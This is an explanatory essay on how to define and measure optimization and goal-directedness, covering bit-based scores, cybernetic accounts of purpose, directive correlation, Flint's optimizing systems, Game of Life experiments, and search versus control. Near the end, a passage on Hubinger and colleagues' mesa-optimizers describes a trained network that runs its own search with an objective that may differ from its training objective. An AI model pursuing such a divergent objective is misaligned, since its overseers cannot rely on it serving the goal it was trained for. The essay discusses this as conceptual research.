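With two outcomes, good and bad, the calculation is simple. Suppose each has probability one half under the baseline, and an action raises the probability of the good outcome to 0.9. The cheapest distribution that does as well is the one the action produced, so the score is

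½ log₂(0.5/0.9) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.74 bits.

If the good outcome has probability 0.99, the score is 2.33 bits. If it is certain, the second term becomes ½ log₂(0.5/0) and the score is infinite, whereas making the bad outcome certain scores only −1 bit. Making a coin come up heads every time would therefore count as infinitely strong optimization, but it scores 1 bit on Yudkowsky's measure.

Impossible outcomes distort this measure too. Suppose the good outcome has a utility of 1, the bad one has a utility of 0, and a third outcome, which has no chance of happening, has a utility of 1,000. A distribution p′ that gives the third outcome a probability of only 0.04% has an expected utility of 0.9, the same as the action achieved. Because p′ diverges from the baseline by less than 0.001 bits, the score for reaching 0.9 drops from 0.74 bits to almost nothing. *Optimisation Measures* describes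 the proposal as "not obviously weird", but the paper's seventh requirement was meant to exclude this kind of weirdness.

Both problems come from the direction of the divergence, and the post allows for other notions of disturbance. With KL(p′‖p) in place of KL(p‖p′), raising the good outcome's probability to 0.9 scores 0.53 bits and making it certain scores exactly 1 bit. The impossible outcome no longer matters, because any p′ that gives it any probability is infinitely far from the baseline. However, the reversed measure loses some continuity, because the score for making the best outcome certain suddenly drops if the second-best outcome improves until it ties with the best.

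Without convex-linearity, single outcomes can't be given scores that average to the score of an action. For example, an equal mixture of the baseline and the 0.9 action gives the good outcome a probability of 0.7. Garrabrant's measure gives this mixture 0.13 bits, while the average of the baseline's 0 bits and the action's 0.74 is 0.37. *Optimisation Measures* compares the lack of scores for single outcomes to having entropy without information.

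| Measure | Middle outcome certain | Half-half gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's, in bits | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Share of utility, in bits | 0 | 0.40 |
| Gain divided by baseline expected utility (after Altair) | 0.29 | −0.14 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| Garrabrant's, in bits | 0.14 | −0.02 |

The gamble does harm according to all of the last three measures. The benefit of the certain outcome is about seven times as large as that harm on Garrabrant's measure and twice as large on the other two.

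### Whether optimization needs utilities at all

Altair later rejected the premise that a measure of optimization should use utilities. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, he says that the ordering in his definition is "emphatically not a utility function". In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he explains that agents need utilities to choose between actions with uncertain results, but optimization in general doesn't involve such choices. Gradient descent, which the square-root program uses, just follows the slope downwards, and natural selection doesn't involve choosing between gambles either. Altair also works with deterministic systems, in which each starting state leads to a single course of events, so there are no gambles to compare.

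One of the people who wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replied that weights might make sense even without an agent. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies could serve as something like utilities. But they admitted that it would be circular to measure the ball's success against utilities inferred from its behaviour.

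The ordinal view has difficulties even when no chance is involved, according to a 2024 critique. A ranking of states doesn't determine how to rank whole histories, since ranks can't be averaged. Comparing final states requires choosing an end time. Comparing the worst, median or best state in each history requires choosing which of these to use, and that choice is also free. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the one before would exclude any process that accepts a temporary loss for a later gain. One reply was that only the latest state matters, and that if an agent values having experienced something, its memory of the experience is part of that state.

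The difficulty is worse when an agent's results depend on chance. The critique compares an agent that reaches the best or the third-best state with equal probability with one that reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. The ranking alone doesn't determine which agent did better. Converting ranks into bits does, but the result depends on the baseline probabilities of the states. With eight equally likely states, the first agent averages 2.2 bits and the second 2.0. If the best state instead has a probability of 1/8, the second-best 1/100, and the top three together 1/2, the first agent averages 2.0 bits and the second about 2.9.

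The preferences are the same in both calculations. Averaging bits treats them as utilities, even though their values depend on how rare the states are, not on how much anyone wants them. Altair's position holds for a single course of events, but comparing uncertain results requires weights, which are better taken from preferences than from a baseline.

### Adding up successive steps

Most optimization happens in steps. *Optimisation Measures* considers a rule that the score for going from p₁ to p₃ should equal the score from p₁ to p₂ plus the score from p₂ to p₃. This resembles Shannon's requirement that the information in two independent events be the sum of the information in each. The paper leaves the matter open and calls it the most interesting direction for future work.

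Altair's relative optimization follows the rule automatically because it is the difference between two states' scores. A ball that goes from tray 5 to tray 8 gains 2 bits whether or not it stops at tray 7 on the way. The rule holds only while the baseline stays fixed, but Altair allows the baseline to change as expectations change.

Garrabrant's measure is not additive over successive improvements. Raising the probability of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.7 scores 0.13 bits, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 scores 0.22, for a total of 0.35 bits. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 in one step scores 0.74 bits.

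For measures that meet the six requirements, the rule limits the choice of yardstick, s. Each step's score is its gain in expected utility divided by s. The gains add up, but the scores do so only if s is the same for every starting distribution. This rules out the standard deviation, which depends on the baseline. It leaves yardsticks that depend on the utilities alone, such as the gap between the best and worst outcomes. These ignore probability, so they can't distinguish an impossible outcome from a likely one.

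Independent tasks raise a separate problem, because their scores do not add up. Suppose someone does equally well on two identical, independent tasks, and total utility is the sum of the two. The gain doubles, but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √2, so dividing the gain by the standard deviation gives the two successes together about 1.41 times the score of one. The gap between the best and worst outcomes also doubles, so dividing by that gap gives the two successes the same score as one.

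## Purpose as feedback and directive correlation

The measures described so far take the preferences as given and depend only on the outcome, so a lucky shot and a skilled one can get the same score. An older line of work tries to distinguish them by how the system behaves. It began in the 1940s, when engineers were building target-seeking machines. Its central idea is that purpose is a pattern in what a system does across different circumstances, so a system can have a purpose without having a mind.

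### Purpose as negative feedback

The founding paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), grew out of wartime work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that they were trying to build a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then proposed a general classification of behaviour based only on an object's output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and how this relates to its input (the outside events that change the object). They left aside the object's internal structure.

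They called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. By this definition, a target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully but a clock does not, because the clock's hands move in an orderly way but not towards any final condition.

| What is divided | One class | The other class |
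|---|---|---|
| All behaviour | Active: the object supplies the energy | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Active behaviour | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Random: a roulette wheel |
| Purposeful behaviour | With feedback: a machine that steers by the light of its target | Without feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Behaviour with feedback | Predictive: a cat running to where a mouse will be | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

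Prediction also has orders. The cat makes a first-order prediction because it predicts only the mouse's path, while someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

This classification uses negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour. Suppose a machine corrects its error in steps, and each correction is k times the current error. The next error is then 1 − k times the last. If k is 0.5, the error halves at every step. If k is 1.5, the machine overshoots, but the error still halves in size, so the machine settles. If k is 2.5, each error is 1.5 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction, so the machine swings ever more widely and misses. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared such a machine to patients with cerebellar disease, whose hand oscillates more and more as they bring a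 glass of water to their mouth. Even when the machine misses, its feedback depends on a particular goal, so finding the feedback can reveal a system's goal without showing how well the system reaches it.

The paper is less clear about behaviour without feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require signals from the goal "at some time", but it also classes the snake's strike as purposeful. These claims are consistent only if signals received before the strike are enough to meet this requirement. The authors also conceded that their definition of purpose was relatively vague.

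The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the paper in 1950, and Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) answered him in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Philosophers have worked ever since on two difficulties from that exchange: simple systems that return to rest, and goals that are missing.

### Directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff thought the fundamental problem of theoretical biology was how blind atoms could obey physics and chemistry and still form organisms whose activities look purposeful. Ashby copied this statement into his journal (1952, now on ashby.info). In *Analytical biology* (1950), Sommerhoff proposed directive correlation to describe purposeful activity in purely physical terms.

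The definition involves three moments. At the first, some condition has the value c. Sommerhoff called this condition the coenetic variable, and it influences two things at the second moment: the environment, E(c), and the system's response, R(c). The goal G is an event at the third moment. The response and the environment are directively correlated towards G, over a set S of possible values of c, if:

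- E(c) and R(c) both change as c varies within S;
- for every c in S, E(c) and R(c) together lead to G;
- E(c) together with the response to a different value, R(c′), does not lead to G.

In other words, each response is the one that its environment requires.

Suppose a gun fires at an aircraft crossing in front of it at a steady speed. The coenetic variable is the aircraft's speed just before the gun fires. If the shell takes 5 seconds to arrive, the gun must aim 500 metres ahead of an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second, and 600 metres ahead of one flying at 120. The gun's sight measures the speed and sets the matching distance. If the gun swapped these two responses, both shots would miss by 100 metres.

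Suppose the sight works, and the correlation therefore holds, for speeds from 50 to 150 metres per second. A second gun has jammed and always aims 500 metres ahead of the aircraft. If a shell destroys anything within 20 metres, this gun still hits aircraft flying at 96 to 104 metres per second. However many it hits, there is no directive correlation, because its aim doesn't vary with the aircraft's speed.

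A single hit gets the same score on Yudkowsky's measure whichever gun fired. If all speeds from 50 to 150 metres per second are equally likely, the jammed gun hits 8% of aircraft. With the jammed gun's results as the baseline, any hit scores log₂(1/0.08), or about 3.6 bits. Over many aircraft, however, the working gun averages 3.6 bits and the jammed one 0.3. The definition of directive correlation includes this comparison, because it concerns what the gun would have done at other speeds.

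The size of S gives a degree of directedness. A gun that copes with speeds from 50 to 150 is more directed than one that copes only with 80 to 120. But if the second gun also corrects for wind and the first doesn't, neither range contains the other, and ranking the guns requires judging how likely or important the various speeds and winds are. Sommerhoff's definition therefore gives a partial ordering of systems. Expressing directedness as a single number requires something like a baseline.

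The gun also shows that directive correlation doesn't require feedback during the action. Once the shell is in the air, it receives no signals from the aircraft, and it misses if the pilot turns. A homing missile could follow the turn, so feedback can let a system succeed in a wider range of circumstances.

### Plasticity and persistence

In 1953, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite treated this kind of range as the mark of goal-directed behaviour. He called behaviour plastic if it can reach the same goal along different causal paths or under different conditions, and called the set of conditions under which it succeeds its variancy. Matthew Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), distinguishes plasticity from persistence, which is the ability to compensate for disturbances along the way. A falcon's hunting is plastic because the falcon heads for its prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because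 the falcon changes course when the prey moves.

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, gave the idea a formal structure in 1961. He described a system by the states of its parts and used the term "primary variation" for a change in one part that would, by itself, take the system out of its goal state G. The system is "directively organized" towards G if its other parts then change in ways that keep it in G or bring it back.

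Suppose a heated house loses 3 kilowatts of heat and its furnace supplies 3 kilowatts, so the temperature is steady. Someone opens a window and the loss rises to 6 kilowatts. By itself, this primary variation would cool the house, but the thermostat raises the furnace's output to 6 kilowatts. If the furnace can supply at most 10 kilowatts, the system can compensate for any loss up to that limit. Nagel held that directive organization comes in degrees, depending on the range of primary variations the system can handle, which in this house is largely determined by the size of the furnace.

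Nagel's definition contains no words such as "purpose" or "intention", and he thought that scientists could in principle restate goal-based explanations without them. Biologists also wanted an objective notion of goal-directedness. According to *Goal attributions in biology*, Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958 to separate this notion from discredited ideas, such as the idea that evolution follows a plan.

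### The marble in a bowl

A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from many starting points and after a push from any direction, so it seems to be both plastic and persistent. Taylor and Nagel discussed a similar case, a pendulum that swings back to its lowest point after a gust of wind. Few people would say that either object has a purpose.

Nagel's answer, which draws on Sommerhoff's work, was to require that the relevant variables be independent. His example of a system that meets this requirement is the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates a steam engine's speed by controlling the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any arm position. The marble fails the requirement because the laws of motion prevent its displacement and the restoring force from varying independently. Near the bottom of a bowl of radius r, a marble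 of mass m at a small distance x from the centre experiences a restoring force of about mgx/r, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

This test depends on what counts as disconnecting the parts. While the governor is connected, the engine's speed determines the position of its arms just as firmly as the marble's displacement determines the force on it. Nagel needs a reason why disconnecting the governor is a fair test but taking away the bowl isn't. Requiring negative feedback, as some later philosophers did, separates the two cases more clearly, because a governor has one part that registers the engine's speed and another that alters the steam supply, and the marble has neither. But this requirement relies on the internal structure that Rosenblueth and his colleagues had tried to leave out.

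The alternative is to accept that the marble is goal-directed to a small degree. Tugby suspects that Rosenblueth and Wiener would have agreed, since they cited a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. Flint's 2020 definition also includes a ball in a valley. Accepting such trivial cases seems better for measurement, because a scale can score them near zero. The marble scores low because it rolls back after a push but not after someone lifts it over the rim.

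### Goals that are missing or too many

In work published between 1959 and 1963, the philosopher Israel Scheffler argued against accounts like Braithwaite's using the example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole but never catches a mouse because none comes out. If plasticity means reaching the goal by different paths, this cat shows none. The goal may not even exist, as when scientists search for a chemical element that isn't there. If the goal can go unreached, the behaviour no longer determines what the goal is, because a cat waiting for a mouse may look exactly like a cat waiting for a bird.

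The obvious repair is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared, but this faces two problems. The cat would have chased the mouse and adjusted to its movements, but Scheffler noted that it would also have gone after a bowl of cream, although it wasn't crouching there for cream. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, adds a case with the opposite problem. If the cat's owner offered it salmon, which it prefers, whenever a mouse appeared, the cat would never catch the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one.

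Excluding such obstacles from the definition is difficult. A complete list would be endless, but defining an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome makes the definition empty, because it then amounts to the claim that the cat catches the mouse unless something stops it. Tugby compares this to attempts to define a live wire as one that would carry a current if a conductor touched it, which fail if a machine cuts the power at the moment of contact. Philosophers have not agreed on how to fix that definition either, and Tugby explores the possibility that goal-directedness is a real property of systems that can't be reduced to facts about what they would do.

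The philosopher Frederick Adams proposed in 1979 that a system's goal is whatever the system represents internally. For a thermostat, this might be the position of the dial. This definition works for the cat if the cat has a mouse in mind, but Tugby doubts that very simple systems literally represent anything. The definition also means that purpose cannot be identified from behaviour alone.

These objections are less serious for a measure of strength than for a definition of purpose. Someone could release a mouse 100 times under varied conditions and find that the cat catches it 60 times. The salmon then lowers the count but does not refute the claim that the cat hunts mice. But if the cat reaches a bowl of cream in all 100 trials, it scores higher for cream, even while it is waiting for a mouse. A high score shows that the cat could reach a target but does not show that it is currently pursuing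 it. The search for a nonexistent element scores zero however resourceful the scientists are, because it cannot succeed under any conditions.

### Direction from outside

More recently, McShea (2012) argues in *Upper-directed systems* that all seemingly goal-directed systems consist of an entity moving within a larger structure that contains and directs it. His examples include organisms seeking food, torpedoes, biological development and evolution. He uses "persistence" to mean returning to a trajectory after an error and "plasticity" to mean finding that trajectory from different starting points.

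With Gunnar Babcock, he developed this into field theory, in which an external field directs the entity inside it. *Field goals* gives the example of a sunflower whose head follows the sun. Without the sun's rays, it would have no direction to follow. A car that steers by satellite signals is directed in the same way. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) discusses a beetle that moves away from a dung pile wherever it starts, and acknowledges that the beetle couldn't do so without its eyes, nerves and muscles. McShea and Babcock also use the theory to question sharp divisions between systems that can intend or prefer things and those that can't.

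Sommerhoff's definition fits the sunflower well. The sun's position is the coenetic variable, since it determines both which way the head needs to face and, through the light, which way it turns. Field theory adds a practical test, in which an experimenter moves or removes the suspected field and sees whether the behaviour changes. If a lamp in a dark room draws the sunflower's head, the experimenter has found what guides the plant without waiting for it to reach a goal. The cat is a harder case for field theory, because it may keep waiting at a hole that no mouse has used for weeks. A defender of the theory would have to find something outside the cat that still directs it there.

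*Living systems are targeted* (2025) disputes whether the theory suits living things. It describes the theory as modelling all systems on artifacts and making their teleology depend on external guidance. The dispute also affects what a measure of directedness would apply to. A sunflower has the same cells and the same ability to turn in the dark as in the light, but it follows something only in the light, so a score based on its behaviour describes the plant and the light together.

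## Optimization as robust convergence to a target

If a score based on behaviour describes the sunflower and the light together, it may be simpler to treat them as a single system. Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an "optimizing system" as a physically closed system that tends to evolve towards a target set from any configuration in a larger basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The system contains both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on.

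In the house example, Flint imagines a sealed chamber containing the builders, their food, a power source, the materials and the blueprint. The basin is every arrangement with able-bodied builders and usable materials, and the target set is every arrangement with a house that matches the blueprint. Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, the definition uses neither preferences nor a baseline. It depends on what the system would do from other starting points and after interference, so inspecting one finished house is not enough to apply it.

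### Overwriting the estimate

Starting from 1, the square-root program's estimate reaches about 1.29 after 100 steps. If someone then overwrites it with 5, where the slope is 460, the next step subtracts a thousandth of the slope, 0.46, and gives 4.54. The next estimates are 4.20, 3.94 and 3.73, and the corrections shrink as the slope gets gentler. An undisturbed run comes within 0.001 of √2 after about 400 steps, while the disturbed run takes about 500.

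Flint writes that the two runs end in exactly the same output if the program has time to converge fully. The code he gives stops slightly earlier, when the slope is within 10⁻⁸ of zero. The undisturbed run approaches √2 from below and the disturbed run from above, so they stop about a billionth apart. The target set is therefore a tiny interval rather than a single number.

The program can recover only from changes to the estimate. Each step subtracts a fraction of the slope, called the step size. If someone changes the step size from 0.001 to 1, the estimates go from 1 to 5 to −455 and then grow in magnitude without limit. Flint describes the system as a physical computer, not just as a point on the number line, so that the analysis also covers damage to the part that corrects the estimate.

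### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint proposes three ways to describe an optimizing system, one of which is robustness. A system's robustness is the number of dimensions along which it can be perturbed and still end up in the same place, together with how large those perturbations can be. A ball in a valley still reaches the bottom if its position or speed changes, but not if it becomes a cube. A robot in the valley with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can also lift the ball over a barrier. Flint concludes that the ball alone optimizes weakly and the ball with the robot more strongly, with a continuous range in between. The robot also adds weaknesses, since flipping one bit in its memory could disable it, while very few microscopic changes would stop a ball from rolling.

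Duality is the extent to which a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot moving a vase divides easily into the robot and the vase. A tree doesn't divide this way, although it grows towards full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump. Its DNA can't easily be singled out as the optimizing part, because every cell has a copy and the DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell. Flint therefore argues that there isn't always an answer to whether a given part is the optimizer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

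The robot is clearly retargetable because its goal depends on a few memory cells, whereas a ball in a valley has no such component. The tree falls in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape would require changing the genes in all its cells at once.

Besides the billiard balls, Flint rejects a satellite as an optimizing system, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. He calls the universe as a whole at most an extremely weak optimizing system. It tends towards maximum entropy, but nearly all possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy, so the target set is almost as large as the basin.

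These verdicts depend on the choice of target set. Cutting a branch off a tree changes its final shape, but the tree still reaches the target because Flint's target includes every full-grown shape. Billiard balls likewise always reach the set of arrangements in which every ball is at rest, which is far smaller than the set of all positions and velocities. A commenter on the essay pointed out that drag slowly pulls the satellite down, so it is an optimizing system if the target is a pile of junk on the Earth's surface. Any rockets that keep it in orbit are then the perturbation.

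Even so, the definition rules out choosing whatever result occurred as the target. The exact arrangement in which the billiard balls stop can't be the target, because a small push would have led to a different arrangement.

### The bottle cap

Filan, who credits Demski with the example, used a bottle cap as a counterexample to definitions that compare what happens with what would otherwise have happened. The cap keeps the water within a much smaller set of configurations than it could otherwise reach, so a measure that scores smaller sets of outcomes higher would give the cap an enormous score. Suppose a half-litre bottle stands in a room 65,536 times its size, and without the cap all the water would evaporate and spread evenly. Keeping one molecule in the bottle then counts as 16 bits of optimization, and keeping all 1.7 × 10²⁵ of them counts as about 2.7 × 10²⁶ bits. Filan thinks the cap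 is just a rigid object that an optimizer designed.

Flint excludes the bottle cap because the target set is no smaller than the basin. The water ends up in the bottle only if it started there, so the system just stays as it is, like a rock on a beach. He adds that the system isn't robust, because if someone moves a single molecule outside, the cap doesn't bring it back. He acknowledges that this is the same reason, since a system that brought molecules back would have a basin larger than its target.

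The basin consists of the configurations from which the system reaches the target. One commenter thought that Flint had chosen it arbitrarily and could have included configurations with water outside the bottle, but an ordinary cap doesn't get that water back in. The commenter also imagined a cap that lets molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, every stray molecule would eventually hit this cap and enter, so the basin would include configurations with water anywhere in the room, and the bottle would be an optimizing system. (Such a cap would need a supply of energy to avoid violating the second law of thermodynamics.) Flint accepted a similar case, a container that evaporates water and condenses it in one place, and compared it to a ball rolling downhill.

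He is therefore right to exclude the ordinary cap, but only for the target of keeping water inside. The water in a capped bottle settles at the bottom again after shaking, and the cap springs back into shape after a slight squeeze.

### Every attractor optimizes

Other simple systems also qualify as optimizing systems. A metal bar with one hot end evolves towards an even temperature, and it does so again if someone heats the other end. In reply to a commenter's question, Flint agreed that adding a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy would make the galaxy an optimizing system.

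A review that appears with *The ground of optimization* points out that the definition describes what dynamical systems theory already calls an attractor. It also calls the clause about perturbations redundant, because a system pushed to another point in the basin will converge from there anyway. Its main objection is that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer a whole class of environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. If discussions of AI risk were about optimizing systems in general, they would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which require very different solutions.

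Dovetail accepts that attractors optimize. *Defining optimization* calls this "boring optimization" and suggests that agents are the more interesting class. Altair likewise treats agency as a special kind of optimization, which also includes balls rolling into basins.

Altair also works with dynamical systems, but his test is whether a trajectory (the sequence of states from one starting point) moves up an ordering. In his example, space probes on a foggy planet roll to the bottom of craters that nobody could see from above. Later, a rocket carries samples back to Earth. A probe of almost any design would roll down, while the rocket works only if many parts are exactly right.

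Suppose the crater floor makes up 1/1,024 of the area where the probe might have stayed, and Earth makes up a billionth of the space where the samples might have ended up. With those baselines, the probe scores 10 bits and the samples about 30. But the probe is more robust in Flint's sense, at least to changes in its construction, because a small fault could ruin the rocket's flight. The rankings differ because Altair measures how unlikely the destination was, while Flint considers how much interference the system can withstand.

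### Closed systems and finite times

Requiring the system to be closed causes another problem. A commenter objected that entropy doesn't decrease in a closed system, so no such system can go from many possible configurations to few. Liouville's theorem makes this objection precise for classical mechanics. It states that the volume of a set of microscopic states of a closed system stays constant as the states evolve. When a ball comes to rest in a valley, the ground gets slightly warmer, and the exact vibrations of the ground's atoms still depend on where the ball started. The target set is smaller than the basin only if we track the ball and ignore the vibrations. Flint allows a system to converge along some dimensions and not others, and closed physical systems can meet his definition only because of this.

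Even this partial convergence doesn't last, because the power source in the builders' chamber eventually runs out and everything in the chamber decays into a uniform gas. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or requiring convergence only up to some time T. *Defining optimization* raises a similar difficulty for ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread out over the whole state space, and concludes that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory. The result then depends on the choice of T, since the chamber tends to contain a house after two years but rubble after ten thousand.

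### Goals without a destination

Some goals have no target set. A person who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever speed they reach, and Flint notes that someone working to make money has no upper limit on their bank balance. One commenter suggested replacing the target set with a utility function that tends to increase despite perturbations. Flint answered that every system would then count as an optimizer, because someone can always find an ordering that fits what the system did.

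The commenter replied with a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone takes the rock out of the box, nothing else happens, so the only utility function that fits is one that gives every state the same value, which is as trivial as a target set that contains every configuration. Flint then accepted that an ordering might work if there were a way to measure how tightly it constrains the system. He still wanted the definition to pick out systems that recover after being disturbed. For example, the traveller's speed might start rising again after a flat tyre.

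Another commenter objected that Flint's definition requires a process that unfolds over time, whereas some programs solve a problem without improving an estimate. For example, a program can minimize (x − 3)² by setting the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and solving for x = 3. One reply was that the computer's state before the run can serve as the starting point. This provides a basin but not robustness, because the program has no later step that would correct the error if someone overwrote an intermediate result.

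### Exact definitions in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) tests Flint's ideas in a world with exact rules. John Conway's Game of Life is an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The game has no built-in boundary between an agent and its environment, since both are patterns of cells.

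| Flint's example | Pattern in Life | What the pattern does | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block, a square of four live cells | Stays the same, but is easy to destroy | No |
| Satellite | Glider, which travels diagonally | Doesn't return to its path after a disturbance | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater | Destroys gliders that hit it in the right way, then recovers | Yes |
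| Ball with robot | Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Seeks out other patterns and consumes them | Yes |

The study calls everything around a pattern its context. A pattern p is robust for a target P within a set of contexts C if the game eventually reaches P whenever p is placed in a context from C. The basin of attraction is the largest such set of contexts. For example, an eater is robust for the target "only the eater is left" when the context contains nothing but gliders heading towards it.

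Perturbations are part of the starting context, even when they take effect later. For example, a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so one that starts 25 cells away diagonally will arrive after about 100 steps. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* acknowledges that this differs from changing cells while the game is running, as someone with a debugger could.

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* also defines retargetability. A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change turns it into a pattern that is robust for that goal, with the same set of contexts for every goal. For example, rotating a glider gun, which keeps producing gliders, can send them into any quarter of the board. Similarly, a pattern that works as a computer can produce different outputs when its input is changed. But a stray glider could also change that input,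 so the paper suggests that being easy to retarget may conflict with being robust.

Trivial cases remain a problem even when the rules are exact. The study originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system because small groups of added cells die out. It withdrew the example because any finite pattern does the same if the added cells are far enough away. A commenter noted that the block recovers from the loss of any one of its cells, because the missing cell has exactly three live neighbours and comes back to life. The block therefore has a basin of at least five configurations and a target of one, which makes it a weak optimizing system, unlike a bottle cap.

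### From a definition to a number

In the comments on his essay, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin. Taking the logarithm gives a score in bits, log₂(basin/target). For the square-root program, the basin around the positive root extends from 0 to about 15.9, and the target interval is about 1.25 billionths wide, so the score is about 34 bits.

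This score is easy to inflate. One commenter described a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. If the variable has 8 binary digits, the program reduces 256 possible values to one and scores 8 bits. With 64 digits it scores 64 bits, although the task is no harder. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* considers measuring size by counting patterns, counting their live cells or finding how long a description they need, but doesn't find a clearly correct option.

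The ratio can also fail to distinguish a ball alone from a ball with a robot. Suppose the ball can start in any of 64 positions, one of which is the bottom. The score is 6 bits with or without the robot. Now suppose there is either no barrier or a barrier in one of three places, each of which blocks half the starting positions. With the robot, all 256 combinations of ball and barrier lead to one of the 4 in which the ball is at the bottom, so the score is still 6 bits. Without the robot, only 160 combinations do, and the score is 5.3 bits, which is only 0.7 bits lower even though the robot overcomes every barrier.

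Measuring robustness directly requires a way to weight perturbations. A commenter observed that flicking a switch is a tiny physical change but can stop a powerful machine. He argued that measuring the size of a perturbation in an interesting way requires already knowing which part of the system does the optimizing, a question Flint had hoped to avoid. A probability distribution over perturbations would give a definite number, the chance that the system still reaches its target. But someone would have to justify the distribution, just as users of Yudkowsky's measure have to justify a baseline.

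Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed measuring one object at a time. A task consists of an environment and a target set, and an object solves the task if adding it to the environment creates an optimizing system for that target. The object's performance depends on how quickly and robustly the system reaches the target. This brings back the division between object and environment, but it makes it possible to compare two objects in the same environment, such as two robots in the same valley.

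Speed and robustness can conflict, however. Raising the square-root program's step size from 0.001 to 0.01 brings a run that starts at 1 within 0.001 of √2 in about 40 steps instead of 400. But overwriting the estimate with 6 sends the faster program to −1.41421, while the slower one still returns to √2. Shah's proposal doesn't determine which program performs better.

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) studies creatures in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. It builds on Francis Heylighen's 2023 proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that perturbations don't push it out of its basin of attraction. A Lenia creature's attractor is its own self-maintaining shape, so its goal may simply be to persist. The study suggests that a measure of goal-directedness might be derived from properties such as the attractor's number of dimensions and the shape of the basin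 near its edge. It doesn't provide such a measure, and it leaves open whether the basin's geometry alone could support a general one.

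## Optimizers as systems that search, and how search differs from control

Flint's definition counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system because of where the ball ends up. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and his colleagues instead define an optimizer by its internal process. The system must search through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score high on an objective that it represents explicitly. On AXRP, Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic."

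A program that compares possible chess moves and picks the most promising one meets the definition. A ball in a valley and a bottle cap don't, because neither compares anything. A thermostat represents its target temperature but doesn't search. The definition also excludes most image classifiers. Training has optimized them to make few errors, but they don't usually search for anything themselves.

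The square-root program is a borderline case because its successive estimates look like candidates, but it needs only the slope to correct each one and doesn't need to calculate how good the estimate is. Hubinger and his colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, even though many of them follow a slope in the same way.

Machine learning motivated the definition. *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses the term "base optimizer" for a learning algorithm that searches through possible settings of a neural network's parameters. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

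In the discussion under *Selection vs Control*, one of Hubinger's co-authors explained why they had focused on search. Given a very different input, a system that searches will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a system that doesn't search seems more likely to stop working. The co-author had fairly low confidence in this argument and would have preferred a definition based on behaviour, since behaviour causes the damage, but they hadn't found one that worked.

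### Selection and control

Demski objected that the definition excludes plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated environments with no apparent search or explicit target. He distinguishes selection from control and counts both as optimization.

His typical case of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly modifies a candidate, scores the result and decides whether to keep it. It can try any candidate, and only its final output matters. His typical case of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies a single path on which every turn affects which turns are still possible.

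Yudkowsky's measure fits selection more easily than control. If a program evaluates 1,024 routes and outputs the best one, it scores 10 bits against a baseline of picking a route from the list at random, and anyone with the list can check this. For a missile that hits its target, the score depends on what would have happened otherwise. The hit scores about 10 bits if the baseline is a missile with locked fins that would have hit one time in 1,000, but only 2 bits if the baseline is a missile that flies to where the target was at launch and would have hit one time in four. An observer may also have to infer what the missile was aiming at.

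Demski's examples form a rough scale:

| System | Senses and corrects | Models its surroundings | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Plant | Yes, in many ways | Not obviously | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes, simply | Probably not; it uses formulas |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the chess program is an optimizer by the 2019 definition. Demski thinks systems become agent-like before they meet that definition, and suggests that bottle caps could score very low and thermostats high on a measure of "control power".

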